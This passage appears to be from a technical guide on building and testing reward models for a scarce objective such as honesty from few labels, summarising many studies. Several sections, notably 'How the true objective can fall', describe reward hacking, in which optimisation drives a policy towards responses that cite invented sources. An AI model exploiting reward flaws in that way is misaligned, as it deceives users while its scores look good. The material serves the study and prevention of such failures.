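Meta-learning also needs many tasks to learn from. PRISM supplied more than 600 training users, but a team might have only five or ten objectives with plenty of labels. In robotics, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (*PrefO2O*, 2026) tested an earlier meta-learned reward model with three source tasks and 100 labels for each. It did poorly on new tasks, even with 100 labels from each new task. The method's original experiments had used about ten thousand labels across ten tasks.

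### Adding a low-rank correction

A mixture can't learn anything its basis lacks. Low-rank adaptation, the LoRA method used earlier for ensembles, can change the features themselves. Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, apply it to reward models for robots. If a layer of the original network multiplies its input $c$ by a weight matrix $\psi_0$, the adapted layer computes

$$h = \psi_0 c + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,\psi_B\psi_A c$$

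Training updates only $\psi_A$ and $\psi_B$, while the original weights $\psi_0$ stay frozen. If $\psi_0$ is a 256 × 256 matrix, as in the hidden layers of these networks, it contains 65,536 weights. With a rank $r$ of 16, the two added matrices together contain 8,192. Because $\psi_B$ starts at zero, the adapted model initially gives the same rewards as the original.

Marta and colleagues wanted to prevent what they call *catastrophic reward forgetting*. In one example, a robot could already close a drawer, and they trained its reward model further on 200 preferences for approaching from the right. Ordinary fine-tuning changed all the weights, and the new reward favoured such a narrow set of movements that the robot might push the table instead of the drawer.

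They tested six simulated tasks with two label budgets each. A hand-written style reward generated the preference labels, about 10% of which were wrong. The table shows three of the tasks. Higher scores are better, but scores are only comparable within a task.

| Task | Labels | Original task: FLoRA | Original task: full fine-tuning | New style: FLoRA | New style: full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
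| Cheetah | 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |
| Cheetah | 50 | 450 | 319 | −41 | −45 |
| Walker | 50 | 482 | 328 | 633 | 722 |
| Walker | 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |
| Drawer | 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Drawer | 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |

FLoRA preserved the original task better in all 12 comparisons. It learned the new style better in only eight, including three of the six with the smaller budget. Many of the differences in how well the style was learned are within the variation between runs. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a low-rank correction protects the old reward, but mixed evidence that it learns a new one from fewer labels.

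For an under-represented objective, the second ability matters more. A team that wants a separate honesty score still has the original helpfulness model, so it loses nothing if the copy forgets helpfulness. Starting from the old reward can even make honesty harder to learn, because the copy at first prefers the more helpful response in every conflict pair, and the few honesty labels have to reverse those preferences.

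### Checking that the labels matter

Some reward models can adapt without training when the labelled pairs are included in the prompt as examples. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models learn from the labels or only from the text. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels so that the examples described a user with the opposite taste. After the swap, 86% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same.

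The examples still improved accuracy on the training data enormously, in one case from 48% to 97%. The models may have picked up cues such as the topics a user asks about. Their alternative writes each labelled pair directly into a weight matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^\top$$

Here $k^+$ and $k^-$ are the model's internal activations for the preferred and rejected responses, and $v$ is a direction derived from the reward head. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the update, so the update necessarily depends on the labels. Every pair shares the same $v$, so the total change to each matrix has rank one. The method outperformed competing methods by up to 5.85 points.

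Some models that read examples do use their labels. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one that, when the labels are reversed, follows the reversed standard more closely as the number of examples grows. Going from 1 example to 64 also raised its average RM-Bench score by about 10%. A team can run the same test in minutes by reversing the labels on its own honesty examples.

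### From new users to new objectives

Nearly all of these tests concern a new person's taste or a new style of robot movement. Because people's tastes overlap so much, a basis learned from some people probably covers most of what the next person wants. A basis learned from helpfulness, harmlessness and coherence may not cover honesty as well. None of the three main studies held out an objective, adapted to it from 20 or 200 labels, and measured accuracy on conflict pairs.

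Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. For each of 550,000 ordinary comparisons, they took the difference in features between the preferred and rejected responses. They built a basis from the directions in which these differences vary most, and tested the first 100 directions as reward heads on qualities that the comparisons had never labelled separately.

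With a 2-billion-parameter model, the best head for humour ranked 96.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on all the comparisons. The figures were 79.8% and 50.6% for user-friendliness, and both were 88.1% for scientific rigour. General preference data can therefore contain a usable direction for a quality that the overall score reflects only weakly.

However, Luo and colleagues picked these best heads using the test pairs, and a team with 20 labels would have more trouble finding them. Each direction can count for or against a response, which makes 200 candidates. A useless candidate gets at least 16 of 20 pairs right 0.6% of the time, so about one would do that well by luck.

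Their method for new users weights all the heads rather than choosing one. Each head's weight is proportional to $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is its average loss on the new labels. These weights barely favour good heads over bad ones. If one head has a loss of 0.2 and 99 useless heads have 0.69, the good head gets only 1.6% of the weight. Summing the losses over 20 pairs instead of averaging them would give it over 99%, but a head that fit those pairs by luck could get that weight instead.

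A team can run the missing experiment itself, using an objective that has many labels. It could hide all but 20 of them, build the basis from the other objectives, and measure accuracy as it restores the hidden labels. If accuracy levels off early, the objective probably lies outside the span of the basis.

### Transfer without labels from the target

All of these methods use some labels from the new user or task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens without any. It uses *weak-to-strong* training, in which a large student model learns only from the predictions of a small teacher model. The teacher learns from correct labels on half of a dataset, then predicts preference probabilities for the other half. The teacher stands in for people supervising a system more capable than they are.

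The study uses three helpfulness datasets and three harmlessness datasets. Each student was trained on one dataset, then tested on the other two in the same category without further training. The table gives accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama student with a 1-billion-parameter teacher. Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the two parts of HH-RLHF.

| Trained on | Tested on | Teacher | Student | Large model, correct labels from the training dataset | Large model, correct labels from the test dataset |
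|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 74.0% | 75.7% | 79.3% | 79.3% |
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 53.0% | 54.4% | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 63.9% | 68.7% | 73.5% | 77.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 85.9% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 61.6% | 64.2% | 64.9% | 72.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 77.0% | 79.2% | 81.2% | 91.1% |

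The HelpSteer3 student was right three times out of four on its training dataset but barely beat chance on Anthropic Helpful, although both datasets are meant to measure helpfulness. Across three existing training methods, students that had beaten their teacher on the training dataset did no better than the teacher on the new dataset in seven of 36 transfers.

Better labels would not have closed most of the gap on new datasets. Students trained in the ordinary way scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on the new dataset's own labels, and 5.2 points of that gap remained even when the large model had correct labels from the original dataset. More data of the same kind also leaves most of the error in place, as it does with a basis that lacks caveats.

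The study can't identify the cause because the datasets differ in several ways. Preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful, and the annotators followed different rules. Transfer without target labels went better in *PrefO2O*, where robots learned new tasks about as well as they did with labels for those tasks. But the robot tasks were closely related, and a movement that wastes effort is probably bad in all of them.

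### Holding features near the pretrained ones

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset distorts features that would have been useful on others. Their remedy, called *representation anchoring*, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving away from it:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{d\,T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - h_t^{\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

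Here $h_t$ and $h_t^{\text{ref}}$ are the two models' final-layer features at each of the response's $T$ tokens, and $d$ is the number of features. The full loss adds this penalty for both responses in a pair. The penalty lengthened training by about 14% and adds no computation after training.

Anchoring raised the HelpSteer3 student's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, slightly above that of the model trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels. All the students were already rank-16 corrections to a frozen model, so low-rank training alone had not protected the features. Halving the rank raised accuracy by only 1.4 points. On UltraFeedback, a penalty on changes to the weights instead of the features did better than anchoring, but it did worse on Anthropic Helpful.

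Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with the three existing methods. That count slightly overstates its advantage, because it includes 12 comparisons on the training datasets and counts each of the 24 transfers twice, once by the student's gain over its teacher and once by a *net transfer score*, which subtracts any loss on the training dataset. Anchoring came first in 11 of the 24 transfers when judged by accuracy on the new dataset alone. But it was more consistent than the other methods and never fell below its teacher on the training dataset.

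It still failed clearly in one case. A Qwen student with 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer3, was 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful than its 1.7-billion-parameter teacher. Changing the strength of the penalty or the layer it applied to did not fix this. The large model also scored below the teacher when trained on correct HelpSteer3 labels. Le and colleagues did not test whether a few labels from Anthropic Helpful would have been enough.

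## Testing the new reward and using it alongside others

A team with 300 honesty labels must decide how many to hold out for testing. It can't test a reward model on the model's own training labels, because the model may have memorised them, but each label held out leaves less training data.

### How many pairs to hold back

If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly, testing it on $n$ random pairs estimates that share to within about $\pm1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, with 95% confidence. At 70% accuracy, the margin is ±9 percentage points for 100 pairs and ±4.5 for 400. By holding back a third of its labels for testing, the team could tell that a model with 70% accuracy is better than guessing, but not that it is better than a model with 65% accuracy.

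Testing two models on the same pairs reduces the margin of error, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 15 of 100 pairs and the newer model is right on 10 of those, it leads by 5 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8. If each model were tested on a separate set of 100 pairs, the standard error would be about 6.3.

The team can also use every label for both training and testing through cross-validation. It splits the labels into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part it was not trained on. The result measures the training method rather than the final model, and it is no longer a fair test once the team uses it to choose between methods. If the team compares ten equally good versions on 100 pairs, the one with the highest score can look up to 7 points better than it is.

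The test pairs should be a random sample of the responses that the reward will score. Pairs from active querying are unsuitable because an acquisition rule picks unusual ones. People should label the test pairs, even if a judge labelled the training data. Otherwise the test measures agreement with the judge, and copying the judge's biases raises the measured accuracy.

### A separate figure for conflict pairs

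In the earlier example, a model that had learned only helpfulness ranked 950 of 1,000 honesty pairs correctly. A better model that also ranked half of the other 50, the conflict pairs, correctly would score 97.5% instead of 95%. A random sample of 100 test pairs would include only about five conflict pairs to show that difference. A sample of 400 would include about 20, enough to estimate accuracy on conflict pairs to within ±22 points. Narrowing that margin to ±10 points would take about 100 conflict pairs, which would require about 2,000 random pairs.

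Looking for likely conflicts takes fewer labels. The team could score a large pool of pairs with its helpfulness reward, have a judge pick the more honest response in each, and flag the pairs where the two disagree. If it flags 10% of the pool and 40% of those are real conflicts, 100 labels on flagged pairs yield 40 conflict pairs instead of five. The team still needs labels on unflagged pairs, since the judge will miss some conflicts, and it has to weight the two groups by their share of the pool when it computes overall accuracy.

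Average scores on published benchmarks can also hide a model's weaknesses. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tests six dimensions of preference separately, because a single ranking test doesn't show how a model does on each one, and finds that reward models often struggle to capture several at once. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the top model averaged 84.1%, but scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers and only 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions.

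### Why pair accuracy is not enough

Training pushes a policy toward the responses that the reward model scores highest, so errors at the top of the ranking matter more than errors between random pairs. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of diverse preferences, a strong reward model ranked 70% of pairs correctly, but no model picked the best of four responses more than about 49% of the time.

Accuracy is still a useful first filter. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven tests of ordinary skills. A model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices. But when they used 17 of the reward models for reinforcement learning, those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and policy came from the same line of models and trained on similar prompts. Without that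 match, even top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. A team that adapts an existing reward model should therefore check which model it descends from.

### Testing the reward under selection

Best-of-n sampling offers a cheap test before any policy training:

1. Sample 64 responses to each of 50 prompts from the policy.
2. For n = 1, 4, 16 and 64, take the first n responses and keep the one that the new reward scores highest.
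3. Have trusted raters score the chosen responses for honesty, without telling them n.
4. Compare the average ratings as n grows.

This takes at most 200 ratings. The KL divergence from the original policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it rises from 0 at n = 1 to 1.8 at n = 16 and 3.2 at n = 64. If the reward is good, the ratings keep rising as n grows, though more slowly. If they level off or fall while the reward's own scores climb, the team has found the point beyond which optimisation does harm. Raters can also compare each chosen response with one from a fixed reference model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) covers this design in its method for estimating best-of-n performance from existing samples.

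Passing this test doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will go well. Zhang and colleagues used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning in their experiments on SMORM, the joint reward model described earlier, with a gold reward model in place of raters. One rival method, GRM, improved the gold score under reinforcement learning but lowered it under best-of-n as n grew towards 405. Another, ODIN, did the reverse. The team should therefore repeat the ratings on checkpoints of the policy during training.

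### Two rewards in one sum

Suppose a team adds an exact helpfulness reward to an honesty reward learned from few labels. The two scores are independent, each has a standard deviation of 1 across the policy's responses, and they have equal weight. The best of 16 draws from a bell curve lies 1.77 standard deviations above the average. Selecting on the sum splits this between the two scores, and each rises by

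$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt 2} = 1.25$$

Both reward scores rise by 1.25, and the whole gain in helpfulness is real. But if the honesty score has a correlation of only 0.5 with true honesty, and its errors are unrelated to helpfulness, true honesty rises by half as much, about 0.6. The reward scores don't show this shortfall, because both rose by the same amount.

Doubling the weight on honesty raises the true gain in honesty to 0.79 but lowers the gain in helpfulness from 1.25 to 0.79. To maximize total gain, the team would instead halve the weight on honesty, because a noisy reward yields less true gain for each unit of selection. Tuning the weights for total gain can therefore leave too little weight on the objective that the new reward was meant to protect.

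The example also shows how imprecise estimates from a small test set can be. For bell-shaped scores, a correlation of $\rho$ corresponds to a pair accuracy of $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to 67%. A measured accuracy of 70% ± 9 points means a correlation between 0.34 and 0.79, and a true gain in honesty between 0.42 and 0.99. With 400 test pairs, the range for the gain narrows to between 0.58 and 0.87.

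### How the true objective can fall

Random error makes the gain smaller but doesn't reverse it. A systematic error can, because selection seeks out the responses that trigger it. Suppose 1% of the policy's responses cite invented sources. The honesty reward mistakes this for openness and gives them a score of 4, above nearly all others, while their true honesty is −2. For the remaining 99%, the correlation is still 0.5. If the team selects on the honesty reward alone, the averages are:

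| n | Chosen response has invented sources | Honesty reward | True honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 1.15 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.10 | 0.45 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.13 | −0.33 |
| 405 | 98% | 3.98 | −1.94 |

True honesty peaks near n = 10 and then falls sharply, while the reward keeps rising. The flaw lowers pair accuracy only from 66.7% to 65.4%, a drop too small to detect with a test set of 400 pairs. Ratings at n = 16 and n = 64 would usually reveal the flaw.

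The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this process "optimization amplification". In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score under best-of-n rose and fell in a similar way, following $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but it doesn't steer the policy away from the flaw. Gao and colleagues found that adding one to reinforcement learning did not measurably improve the gold score reached at a given KL divergence.

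### When an objective declines in joint training

An objective can also fall when its reward is accurate. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explain this with a covariance law. If a policy takes a small step of size $\eta$ towards a higher combined score $s$, the change in objective $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s)\big]$$

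where the covariance is across the policy's own responses to a prompt. Objective $m$ improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to do well on it. Suppose a team adds three exact, standardised rewards, and honesty has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the other two. Its covariance with the sum is 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2, so honesty falls although nothing is wrong with its reward.

Lu and Jiang tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, plus one of their own, on mathematics problems, with rewards for correct answers, conciseness and clarity. They counted a run as showing interference if one objective fell clearly from its peak while another improved. This happened in 19 of 30 runs, and accuracy fell in all 19. On summaries, coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054 and faithfulness to it rose as the average summary shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

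A control experiment separates interference between objectives from the ordinary instability of reinforcement learning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on accuracy alone had a final accuracy of 0.535, compared with 0.359 when trained on all three objectives. Accuracy fell from its peak by 0.059 when it was the only objective and by 0.141 when there were three. The accuracy reward therefore worked well enough by itself, and most of the decline in the three-objective run came from the other two objectives.

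Interference depended heavily on the base model. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen 2.5 models, and on a Qwen 3 model only the plain weighted sum caused interference. The covariance law does not explain every case. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the combined score was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. The law describes the effect of one small step and does not predict the outcome of a long run.

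A team can tell the two causes apart by tracking both the honesty reward and human ratings of honesty. If both fall, training on the other objectives is making the policy less honest, and a larger weight on the honesty reward may help. If the reward rises while the ratings fall, the reward is faulty, and a larger weight will make the problem worse. The team can also check the reward by training a policy on it alone.

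Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, while conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. The covariance never reached that target, so the method in effect followed a schedule of steadily increasing weight, raising it at every step until accuracy had 74% of the total. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

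### Penalising uncertain scores

If a faulty reward is the problem, the team can lower the scores it is unsure about. Several heads or a Bayesian last layer can supply the uncertainty, as in active querying. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the usual penalties from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

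The expectation is over the plausible values of the reward, which have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The weight of the KL penalty is $\beta$. The formula gives the mean when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest plausible value when $\beta$ is close to zero. The approximation on the right is exact if the plausible values are normally distributed.

Suppose eight of ten heads score a response at 2 and the other two at −2. The mean is 1.2. With $\beta = 1$, the full formula gives −0.46 and the approximation −0.22. With $\beta = 0.2$, the full formula gives −1.7, but the approximation gives −5.9, far below any head's score. The approximation is therefore risky when $\beta$ is small and a minority of heads disagrees sharply.

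In the example of invented sources, a penalty would work if the heads disagreed about the responses containing them. With $\beta = 1$, a standard deviation of 3 would cut those responses' score from 4 to −0.5, so selection would rarely choose them. If all the heads made the same mistake, there would be no penalty. The penalty also lowers the scores of the kinds of honest response that the few labels barely cover, such as a plain "I don't know", so it can discourage the behaviour the team is trying to teach.

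*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which tested ensembles on noisy labels, provided early evidence that penalties help. Hahami and colleagues report that combining scores cautiously reduced reward hacking in that paper, and that later work found similar benefits but also errors shared by all members of an ensemble. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward model itself cautious, training it to give low scores to the policy's responses while still fitting the preference data.

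A newer method, proposed by Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, adjusts how much the policy learns from each response. Many training methods score a group of responses to one prompt and subtract the group's average from each score. In their example, a padded response wrongly scores 20 and lifts the average to 9. A good response that scores 8 is then below average, so the policy learns to avoid it. The method multiplies each response's influence by $\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}/(\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}})$, which is close to zero when the score is very uncertain. They say in the abstract that this reduces reward hacking, but the reported experiments measure only how accurate the more confident scores are and do not include a trained policy.

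### Constraints in place of sums

In a sum, a large gain in helpfulness can pay for a loss of honesty. A constraint rules out this exchange, at least on average:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{help}}] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{honest}}] \ge b$$

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which uses this form with a limit on harm. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) allows a separate minimum for each of several objectives. In practice, training includes the constrained reward with a weight that rises while the policy misses the threshold and falls once it meets it.

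This suits a weak reward, because the policy gains nothing by pushing the score far past $b$, where the errors are worst. Choosing $b$ is difficult. One method, described in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), is to train policies on the reward alone and note the score at which their gold evaluation peaks. In the example of invented sources, that score is about 1.8. A team without a gold model would have to find the peak with human ratings.

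The threshold guarantees less honesty than it seems to. If the honesty score has a correlation of 0.5 with true honesty, requiring the score to rise by one standard deviation raises true honesty by only half a standard deviation. A high average score can also hide a few very dishonest responses. Because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, the team should set the threshold on the difference between a response's score and that of a reference response to the same prompt, not on the raw score.

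Published results for constrained methods are mixed. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that its constrained method gave 1.3-billion-parameter models higher rewards than competing methods did, but this does not show how well the method works when a reward is faulty. One of the nine methods Lu and Jiang tested was also constraint-based. On one Qwen 2.5 model, it ended with an accuracy of 0.44, slightly above COVER's, but this was at least 0.10 below its peak, and its responses were three to four times as long as COVER's.

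A *soft minimum* needs no threshold. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, standardise each objective's rewards within a group of responses and combine them as

$$-\frac{1}{k}\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{-kZ_j}\Big)$$

where $Z_j$ is the standardised reward for objective $j$. This is Hahami and colleagues' formula again, applied across objectives instead of across heads. With $k = 2$, a response that scores 2 on one objective and −1 on another gets −0.65, while one that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.5. A plain average would treat them as equal.

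Montero and colleagues trained models on medical questions that each had 5 to 17 criteria. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter model's HealthBench scores, averaged over five runs.

| How training combined the criteria | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of standardised rewards | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| One overall verdict from the judge | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Strict minimum | 0.243 | 0.157 |
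| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

The soft minimum clearly beat the average at the end of training. Its lead over the single verdict is less certain, because the final scores varied widely between runs, and at 7 billion parameters the single verdict ended slightly ahead (0.160 against 0.152).

Using a minimum is risky for a scarce objective because it gives the most weight to the reward with the lowest score, whether or not that reward is reliable. Montero and colleagues tested this by flipping half of the labels for one criterion, which turned it into pure noise. Its influence rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the strict minimum and 1.2 times under the soft minimum. HealthBench scores barely changed, but these errors were random, and the policy could not learn to exploit them.

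### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

A team can replace uncertain scores instead of lowering them. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on about 6,800 pairs to compare two responses directly. Its uncertainty is higher for pairs further from the training data. During policy training, the model compares several responses to each prompt, and any pair whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold goes to DeepSeek-R1, a slower judge. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs to the judge. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks.

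| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench: uncertain pairs | RewardBench: random pairs | RM-Bench: uncertain pairs | RM-Bench: random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About a quarter | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42–44% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Uncertain pairs are harder and take the judge longer. On RM-Bench, the largest batch took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. At equal running time, the lead of uncertain pairs over random ones shrinks from 4.8 points to about 3.4.

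The effect on a trained policy was much smaller. Sending 18% of pairs to the judge raised the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of difficult requests, from 28.1% to 29.8%. Sending a similar share chosen at random raised it to 28.5%. Differences of this size may be chance, because sending a random 6% of pairs lowered the win rate to 26.5%, even though the judge is more accurate than the model it replaced.

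Sending only the most uncertain pairs to the judge may miss errors on scarce objectives. On RewardBench's safety pairs, sending the most uncertain 42% of all pairs to the judge raised accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%, while sending random pairs raised it to 91.6%. The model may therefore have been confident about many of the safety pairs it got wrong. As when dividing labels between machines and people, the team should have people label a small random share of the confident pairs. Before using the judge, the team should also check that it is accurate on conflict pairs.
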